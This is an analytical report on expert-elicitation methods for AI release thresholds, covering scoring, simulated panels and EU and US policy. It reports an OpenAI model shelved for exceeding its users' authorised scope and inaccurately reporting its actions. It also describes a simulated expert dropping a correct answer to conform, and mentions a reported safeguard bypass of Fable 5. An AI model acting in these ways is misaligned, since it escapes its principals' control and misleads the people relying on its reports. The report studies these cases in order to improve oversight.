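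A small panel's answer depends heavily on its members if some experts are consistently better than others. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) tested whether some experts are consistently better, using 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. If the differences between experts were only luck, exchanging their answers at random would make little difference, so the researchers shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. Replacing one or two members of a five-person panel could therefore change its answer substantially.

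### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on calibration questions, also called seed questions. The range between an expert's 5% and 95% values should contain the true answer for nine in ten questions.

A simplified version of the score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose an expert's ranges contain the truth for only five of ten questions. A well-calibrated expert's range has a 10% chance of missing the truth, so the probability of exactly five misses is 252 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.149%. Six or more misses add another 0.015%, for a total of about 0.16%.

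| True answers inside the 90% range, out of ten | How often a well-calibrated expert would do this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 9 | 65% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 6 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.16% |

Ten questions are enough to identify a very overconfident expert but not a slightly overconfident one. An expert whose ranges contained the truth for seven of the ten questions would still pass the usual statistical test at the 5% level.

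The full score also depends on where in each range the true value falls. If all ten true values lie between an expert's middle and highest values, every range contains the true value, but the expert is consistently guessing too low. A well-calibrated expert would produce that pattern about one time in 3,000.

Experts could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are and multiplies that score by the accuracy score. Within a panel, accuracy scores often differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, while information scores differ much less, so a narrow range can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score.

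Most experts do badly on this test. Cooke and colleagues report that only 133 of 516 passed at the 5% level, whereas about 490 would have passed if all had been well calibrated. Most panels included one or two who passed. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* cites 21 other studies, with more than 10,000 questions, in which people's ranges were generally too narrow. Physicists have made the same mistake about their own measurements. For over two decades, the margins of error on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded the value now accepted.

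### Does weighting by score help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting by score beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights, which favours weighting by score. Clemen, who had raised this objection years earlier, removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the combined estimate on the missing question. Weighting by score won in nine of 14 studies, a lead that chance alone would produce about one time in five. Lin and Cheng later applied the same method to larger sets and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

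Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts who predict coin tosses, one giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail leaves one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The test then scores this forecast on the removed tail, which the forecast gave only a 32% chance. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the removed toss.

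Their alternative is to set the weights with 80% of the questions and test on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. With ten questions there are 45 splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that they did so in 42 of 49. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while the average accuracy score was worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Narrower ranges may justify lower accuracy in a forecast of food prices, but a release limit often depends on the upper end of the range, where too much confidence is dangerous.

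Weighting also improves single best estimates less than the headline figures suggest. A simple average of the experts' middle values typically had 1.65 times the error of the median of a performance-weighted combination of their full ranges. It had 1.46 times the error of an equal-weight combination of the ranges, which requires no seed questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the ranges, and equal weighting produced only about 13% more error than performance weighting. Even this figure may overstate the benefit of weighting, because the comparison appears to have used the same questions that set the weights.

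An expert's weight can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. One study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different sets of 13 of those questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none to all of it. The 42 wins therefore support the method in general, but not any particular panel's weights. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote these validation studies, but the data are public, so others can check them.

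There is less evidence on group discussion. Hanea and colleagues cite research in which the average of a diverse group's estimates was more accurate and better calibrated than one well-credentialed expert, but averaging doesn't require discussion. They know of no study of how facilitators affect interaction in such groups. In SaferAI's ransomware study, a measure of the spread between the human experts' estimates fell from 0.73 before the discussion to 0.55 after it, but this doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. Organisers could test whether discussion improves accuracy by including seed questions in both rounds and comparing the scores.

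### Seed questions for AI risk

Nobody can ask a panel about past AI-enabled epidemics, but there are other possible seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seed questions by how close they are to the real subject and by whether the answer exists yet. These invented examples would suit the electricity panel:

| | Nobody knows the answer yet | The answer exists, but the experts don't know it |
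|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: in how many of 50 attempts will a new model reach the control network in a test that ends next month? | Reasonably desirable: in how many of 50 attempts did an older model do so in an unpublished test? |
| Related subject | Reasonably desirable: how many ransomware attacks will a national agency record next quarter? | Last resort: how many attacks did a confidential report count last year? |

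Hanea and Nane want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the real ones. Experts who help write them can't join the panel, and the evidence pack must not contain the answers. For AI, the organisers would also have to check whether any expert's employer had run the test a seed question is about.

Unpublished trials are another good source of seed questions. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial with novices, then reported the risk estimates of the 15 members whose predictions were closest. This is a simple form of performance weighting, but one trial isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck. The forecast of when AI would match top virologists could also have served as a seed question, since the answer was known within months.

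Good scores on such questions would not show that an expert can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If an expert gives ten events a 1-in-1,000 chance each and none of them happens, the result fits a 1-in-100,000 chance equally well. Skill may not carry over between tasks either. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. An AI risk model can need both kinds of estimate, including how many more criminals would attack if their chances of success rose.

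### When a panel is the wrong tool

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) considers when it makes sense to ask experts for probabilities. In the talk based on this review, Morgan, like the NRC, says elicitation is no substitute for collecting data, but considers it useful when a decision can't wait for the research.

Morgan also asks whether anyone can predict the quantity in question, which takes more than knowing a lot about the subject. He becomes more doubtful as questions move from facts that science can measure to outcomes that depend on how people and societies behave. By this standard, a panel's estimate of whether a model can write a working exploit is more reliable than its estimate of how many new criminal groups will form or whether a state will release a worm. Experts in the cyber studies disagreed most about such behavioural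 quantities. A developer could replace a doubtful estimate with several stated assumptions, such as 10, 30 and 100 new groups, and see whether the release decision changes.

Even a suitable question needs a numerical answer, because people mean different things by words such as "likely". When senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers differed by a factor of about 10,000. Some would use "likely" for probabilities that others would call "not likely". People would disagree in the same way about how to apply a rule against releasing any model "likely" to cause severe harm.

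Morgan generally prefers showing the range of expert opinion to combining it, and he would never combine estimates before putting them into a non-linear model. A model that multiplies two estimates is a simple example. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 30 attacks with a 30% success rate. They predict one and nine successful attacks, which average five. Averaging the inputs first gives 20 attacks with a 20% success rate, or four successes. SaferAI's simulation avoids this error because it takes all the values in each draw from the same expert.

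### The nuclear record

SaferAI defends its method by citing the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review group reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it did not reject the method.

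Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total, so the study's figure implied less than a 5% chance of any core melt by then. One accident can't prove the figure wrong, but it makes a higher one more plausible. The study was more useful for identifying sources of danger than for estimating the total risk. It had warned about seemingly minor failures, while regulators had been concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe.

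The Commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990. It covered five plants, including the two that WASH-1400 had examined, and dealt with uncertainty much more extensively. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years, according to *Scalable Delphi*.

This history supports using early AI estimates to compare safeguards or decide what to test next. It gives less support to a rule that allows release at 1.9% and forbids it at 2.1%, because such a rule depends on the total, the kind of figure the Commission found unreliable in WASH-1400. AI developers also have less time to improve their estimates, because a frontier model can be out of date within months, while a reactor's life is long compared with the 15 years between the two nuclear studies.

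### Panels of AI models

*Scalable Delphi* tests panels of simulated experts similar to the panels SaferAI uses. One model plays five professional roles, and another instance of it writes the anonymous summary between Delphi rounds.

The researchers couldn't check estimates of real-world harm, so they first tested panels on a related task with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from descriptions of the systems and the other systems' scores. They repeated this for every system on three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The estimates became much worse when the researchers removed the systems' names and descriptions. Memory alone doesn't explain the results, because the models made errors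 of 13 to 19 points when asked to recall the scores on one benchmark without any evidence.

The simulated experts judged their own uncertainty less well. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so *Scalable Delphi* warns against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. This poor calibration matters for any rule that requires, say, 90% of a simulation's draws to fall within a tolerance.

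The researchers then repeated three human studies, including the Cybench pilot. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of five points, which was less than the difference between the two human groups. This does not show that the model is accurate, because the same estimates would have looked far too high if SaferAI had convened only group B. The models may also have learned from the same reports as the human experts, and so share their mistakes.

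The models disagreed most where human experts were least certain. For the most capable AI in the ransomware study, GPT-5.1's median estimate of the number of criminal groups was 27, Opus 4.1's was 175 and the human experts' was 30. Nobody knows how many groups there would be, so the closeness of GPT-5.1's estimate to the experts' doesn't show that either is accurate.

Simulated panels can also look more repeatable than they are. In the first round of the ransomware study, before the simulated experts saw one another's answers, experts run on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and the same role run on different models differed by 4.8. After they saw the answers, the first difference shrank to 0.5, but the second was still 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts. *Scalable Delphi* recommends measuring uncertainty by the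 spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

The clearest use for these panels now is to test a questionnaire. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts started from a ransom of $165,000, while the human experts had started from $550,000. The models' reasoning showed that they had multiplied two figures from the instructions, the average payment of $550,000 and the 30% share of victims who pay. Clearer wording brought every simulated expert's first estimate to within 6% of $550,000. The GPT-5.1 run of the Cybench study cost $1.69 and took five minutes, so organisers could easily check for such problems before bringing in human experts. Newer models may make better estimates, but sponsors would still need evidence that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting harm.

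### Bias from interests, selection and conformity

An expert with a stake in the release may give a low estimate without meaning to mislead. If a sponsor does not exclude such experts, it can calculate the result with and without them. Suppose the two lowest of the electricity panel's five estimates came from the developer's employees. Without them, the median rises from 1% to 3%, and the model no longer meets the 2% limit. The regulator should know that the release depends on these two experts' answers, although this doesn't show that they were wrong.

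The choice of participants can bias the result even if nobody has a financial interest. According to Burgman et al., the pool of technical experts is usually small, and its members have overlapping training and experience, so their judgements are not independent. Morgan wants a panel to include every major perspective in the field, rather than to be statistically representative. The organisers could therefore list the main positions on a question before they invite anyone, and recruit at least one person who holds each. They should also publish how many people declined. In SaferAI's ransomware study, for example, the many specialists who did not take part may have held different views from the nine who did.

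Pressure to conform can lead an expert to abandon a correct answer. In *Scalable Delphi*, a simulated expert using Opus 4.1 interpreted the ransom question as intended and estimated $575,000. The feedback then gave the group's average as $254,000 and mentioned that one estimate was notably higher. The simulated expert cut its estimate to $275,000, giving as its only reason that it had been an outlier. A GPT-5.1 expert in the same position kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably interpreted the question differently.

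People may conform for other reasons, such as wanting to please a senior colleague, but a similar remedy should help. The organisers can circulate the reasons for high and low estimates, but not the average, and ask anyone who changes an answer to name the argument or evidence that persuaded them. They should also report the private first estimates alongside the final ones. If the estimates converge but nobody can explain why, the first estimates may better reflect how uncertain the experts are.

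### A test with parallel panels

A sponsor can measure repeatability directly by running several panels at once. For example, it could recruit 20 qualified experts and randomly assign them to four panels of five. Every panel would receive the same scenario, evidence pack, seed questions, instructions and rule for combining estimates, but each would have its own facilitator and no contact with the others.

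Suppose the regulator's limit is 2%, and the panels' results are 0.8%, 1.4%, 2.6% and 4.1%. Whether the model is released would depend on which panel the sponsor happened to convene. The sponsor could compare the panels' answers step by step, find where they diverge, and pay for a test of that step. Until the test is done, it would be reasonable to treat the limit as exceeded or to require stronger safeguards.

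If all four results fall below 2%, the decision is less likely to depend on who sat on which panel. Agreement between only two panels is weak evidence, because if each result were equally likely to fall above or below the limit, two panels would agree half the time. Four would agree one time in eight, and six would agree one time in 32.

Four panels would cost roughly $40,000 if each cost as much as SaferAI's ransomware panel, but they need not take longer than one. Recruitment would be harder. If experts accepted at the same rate as they did for SaferAI, the sponsor would have to approach nearly 100 people to fill 20 places.

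If every panel receives the same evidence pack, an error in it could mislead them all in the same direction. The sponsor could have a second team prepare its own pack from the same scenario and give it to half of the panels. If the two halves disagree, the sponsor should check the packs before blaming the experts. The sponsor would use the seed questions to check calibration separately, because four panels can agree with one another and all be overconfident.

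## How do companies and regulators use the results?

The European Commission has the clearest official plan for turning scenario exercises into thresholds. In *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, a 2025 tender notice for technical help with AI safety, it asks contractors to hold risk modelling workshops with the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The workshops must produce risk models, scenarios and corresponding thresholds. Other rules in Europe and the United States let companies or officials use expert judgement but don't require a formal exercise. Public accounts of two major release decisions in 2026 point to test results and a reported security flaw, not to a panel or a role-play.

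### The European Commission's workshops

The tender is worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, such as large-scale discrimination. The sixth pays for software to test how models carry out tasks as agents.

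In the five risk lots, the contractors who run the workshops also develop tests that only the Commission can see, fit existing public tests into the same risk framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing models. The AI Office can also order red-teaming or uplift studies. The private tests should help with a problem OpenAI faced with its exploit benchmark, where Astra might have seen the answers in training.

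FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI among the subcontractors. SecureBio will supply biological tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the sociotechnical lot, which began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

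In February 2026, both leaders announced projects they were planning, so the announcements contain no thresholds or workshop results. The tender notice also doesn't specify who must attend the workshops, whether attendees must give probabilities, or what happens if they disagree.

The notice says the workshop thresholds will inform further work on evaluations, so they will first help the contractors decide what to test. The AI Act separately allows the Commission to evaluate a model, ask its provider for safeguards, or restrict its availability. A workshop threshold could influence such a decision, but crossing one will not automatically limit a model's release, and the notice does not oblige the Commission to act.

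FAR.AI's consortium has relevant experience. SaferAI has already run expert panels of this kind, and GovAI's researchers have studied biological risk in detail. But many of the studies the workshops could draw on come from the same few organisations, which may be a weakness. For example, o3 passed SecureBio's virology test, yet novices using o3 gained little in the laboratory. If the workshops base a threshold on that test, the AI Office should ask people outside the consortium to check the choice. A second, independent panel like SaferAI's on ransomware would cost little relative to the tender.

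### The EU Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter item, reports 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to write scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, build a risk model on them, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The company then compares the results with acceptance criteria, which are normally measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess the risks again.

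Each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but it has to write down its criteria beforehand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this stops a company from raising its risk tolerance just before a release.

Expert judgement counts as evidence under the Code, but formal elicitation is optional. The Code lists expert interviews and panels as one of eight example methods for gathering information. The others include web searches, literature reviews, and surveys and consultations with members of the public. A company could therefore comply without convening a panel, although someone still has to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

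That estimate can be very rough. The Code accepts a label such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" probability and "high" impact. Such words can stand for very different probabilities, as Morgan's example of "likely" showed. If a company reports that a catastrophe is "unlikely", the AI Office would have to ask for the figures to learn whether the company's experts said 3% or 0.003%.

A panel's probability also can't serve as a tier by itself, because the Code allows tiers to include risk estimates only in addition to capabilities. A company that asks experts to estimate the yearly chance of a power cut would still have to work out which test results correspond to an unacceptable chance, as SaferAI does with hacking tasks.

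The Code gives forecasts a more direct role in planning. Companies must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and they may use surveys and combined forecasts. Such forecasts can be too late, as when the biology panel expected AI to match leading virologists years later than it did. The safety margin required by the Code must allow for errors like this, because it has to account for sources of uncertainty such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company that relies on forecasts of AI capability should therefore have its safeguards ready well before the median date.

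Another uncertainty is what a company will do if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company advance its own models in response. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). "Exceptional" is open to interpretation, so a company could use a role-play to find out whether its executives would invoke the clause every time a rival moved ahead.

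### California and the federal government

California's Senate Bill 53 also relies on companies to manage their own risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report adds that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

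This approach lets a company use expert estimates as part of its evidence. How useful they are to the public bodies depends on how much the company discloses. An official could check whether the threshold follows from the experts' individual answers if the company shared them along with the questions, but has nothing to verify if the company says only that it "consulted leading experts". According to *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed company frameworks should be as it implements the law.

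The federal arrangements rely on testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

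The order doesn't mention expert elicitation. The NSA's director could still ask specialists what a given test score would mean for an attack on a hospital or a power company, but outsiders would not know. The administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

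If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they apply less to the general method. The government could disclose whether it consulted experts, what kinds of attack they considered and whether they agreed, without publishing any of the tasks.

The framework's review will exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This fits poorly with the published exercises, because both the European role-plays and the computer worm panel pointed to open weights as the riskier form of release. An exemption might be harmless while open models lag behind the most capable closed ones. A threshold based on capability would make that reasoning explicit, because it would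 apply to an open model as soon as the model became capable enough.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | What happens when a model reaches it | Does elicited judgement count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission workshops | Contractors working with the AI Office | It informs the Commission's own tests | Probably, although the notice doesn't specify a procedure |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company, in advance | The company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | Yes, as one optional source |
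| California's SB 53 | Each company | The company follows the practices it has designed and disclosed | The company can choose to use it |
| Federal review | The director of the NSA | The developer may offer the government early access | The order does not mention it |

### Threat modelling inside companies

Companies use scenarios when they write their thresholds. In threat modelling, staff work out who might misuse a model, what steps an attacker would have to complete, and where the model would help most. Outside specialists can correct mistakes about those steps. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, provides for threat-modelling exercises with its own staff and, where necessary, outside experts. At OpenAI, the internal group that approves the threat models can decide which dangers get a threshold.

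A scenario exercise can change a developer's threshold. Suppose a developer plans to restrict any model that can write new ransomware. It invites three professionals who respond to ransomware attacks, and they explain that criminals can already buy good ransomware but lack people who can move through a company's network unnoticed. The developer changes the threshold to cover that ability and makes the malware-writing test a secondary check. The participants don't estimate any probabilities, but the new threshold covers the step where a model would make the most difference.

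A published framework normally contains the threshold and sometimes the scenario, but not the discussion that led to them. Readers of the invented developer's framework would learn that it tests movement through networks, but not that one of the three specialists thought the old threshold was better or that another had a contract with the developer. The Code gives the AI Office some of this information. Signatories must describe whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence decisions to proceed, and report whether such input informed the decision on a particular model. A company can satisfy that requirement with a sentence saying that it received no such input.

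When SaferAI rates companies, it checks whether they state their risk tolerance in numbers. A company that doesn't can call a risk acceptable without contradicting its own policy, even if its experts report a 3% chance of catastrophe. SaferAI also found no sign in one company's framework that the company had consulted the public or regulators about risk tolerance.

### Two release decisions in 2026

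On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released at the start of the month. The company said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

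These accounts attribute the decision to test results, and there is no documented scenario exercise that informed it. An earlier workshop may have helped OpenAI set the threshold, but the public accounts don't include the threshold or how the company chose it.

The tests concerned the model's tendencies, not its capabilities. Most of the published panels estimated how much a model would help a human attacker, so their figures would have been of little use for this decision. A different exercise could have estimated the harm from a given failure rate. An agent that carries out ten million tasks a day and exceeds its authority in one out of 10,000 would do so 1,000 times a day. Experts could estimate how many of those cases would do real damage, such as deleting a customer's records, and how many the customer would notice in time. OpenAI could have used these estimates to explain why a given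 failure rate was too high.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, supports the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not make it. A documented exercise would not fully answer this objection, since OpenAI would still have made the choice. But it would have let a regulator check whether the company had applied a standard it could be expected to apply again, including to a model with more money at stake.

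In June, the federal government had made the decision instead. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) describes the government's response to Anthropic's release of Fable 5, a public model derived from the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both, which effectively forced Anthropic to disable them for customers worldwide. Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic agreed to strengthen the filters, look for security risks proactively and work with officials on protocols, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations.

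The result resembles a conditional deployment threshold, with stronger safeguards on the public model and a more capable model limited to selected users. But officials and the company negotiated these conditions only after the release, in response to one reported flaw, and nothing in Coleman's account suggests that a scenario exercise informed the outcome.

The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 19 days. SaferAI's ransomware panel took eight weeks, and the federal framework allows at most 30 days for early access. A full elicitation is therefore too slow to start after a dangerous flaw is discovered. Officials would need to ask beforehand, for example, what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing a model and which repairs would be enough to restore it. They could then spend a restriction period checking the repairs instead of arguing about what to require.

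### What a usable record contains

An earlier exercise can only help in such a situation if someone who was not there can understand and check it. The electricity panel's record might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and limit | Release to paying customers with account monitoring. The regulator set a limit of 2% a year before the panel met. |
| Exact question | "What is the probability that at least one group like the one described cuts power to a million people for a week or more, within a year of release?" |
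| Scenario and evidence | The full scenario, the model version, and every document the experts received |
| Participants and interests | Five experts, two of them employed by the developer, and the number who declined |
| All estimates | Each expert's first and final answers, with ranges and reasons. The final answers were 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. |
| Rule for combining them | The mean, chosen before the first round, which gave 2.88% |
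| Dissent | The expert who answered 10% expects attackers to get around the monitoring. |
| Decision taken | The developer postpones the release until independent testers have attacked the monitoring. |
| Date of expiry | Six months after the final estimates |
| Conditions for rerunning | Theft of the weights, a failure of the monitoring, or a major improvement in the model |

The exact question put to the panel matters most when circumstances change. If the developer later offers the model to a million free users, anyone who reads the question can see that the panel considered only paying customers. A summary that gave only the risk, "2.88%", would hide this, and a manager might apply the figure to the new release in good faith.

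Recording the decision separately from the estimates also makes clear who is responsible for each. The experts put the risk above the limit, and the developer chose to commission a test. If the developer had released the model anyway, the record would show that it had overruled the panel, and the developer would have to explain why.

The Code already requires some of these elements. Before a release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that justifies its judgement that the risks are acceptable, describes its safety margins, and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a list of conditions for rerunning an exercise. But the Code does not require the signatory to report individual experts' estimates, interests or disagreements. The AI Office's contractors must write a reporting template, and they could easily add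 these items to it.

An expiry date is necessary because gradual change may never trigger one of the listed conditions. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year, so six months may be a reasonable limit for an estimate about hacking. An estimate of how often criminals attacked before AI could stay valid for longer, so the organisers can set different expiry dates for different parts of the risk model and repeat only the questions that have expired.

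Some records will contain information that would help an attacker, as Righetti's reasoning about virus designs might have. The organisers can then give the regulator a full version and publish another that leaves out the dangerous details, says that it does so, and keeps the estimates and the participants' interests. They should decide what to remove before anyone knows whether the results favour the release, because a developer might otherwise claim that the most alarming estimate is too sensitive to publish.
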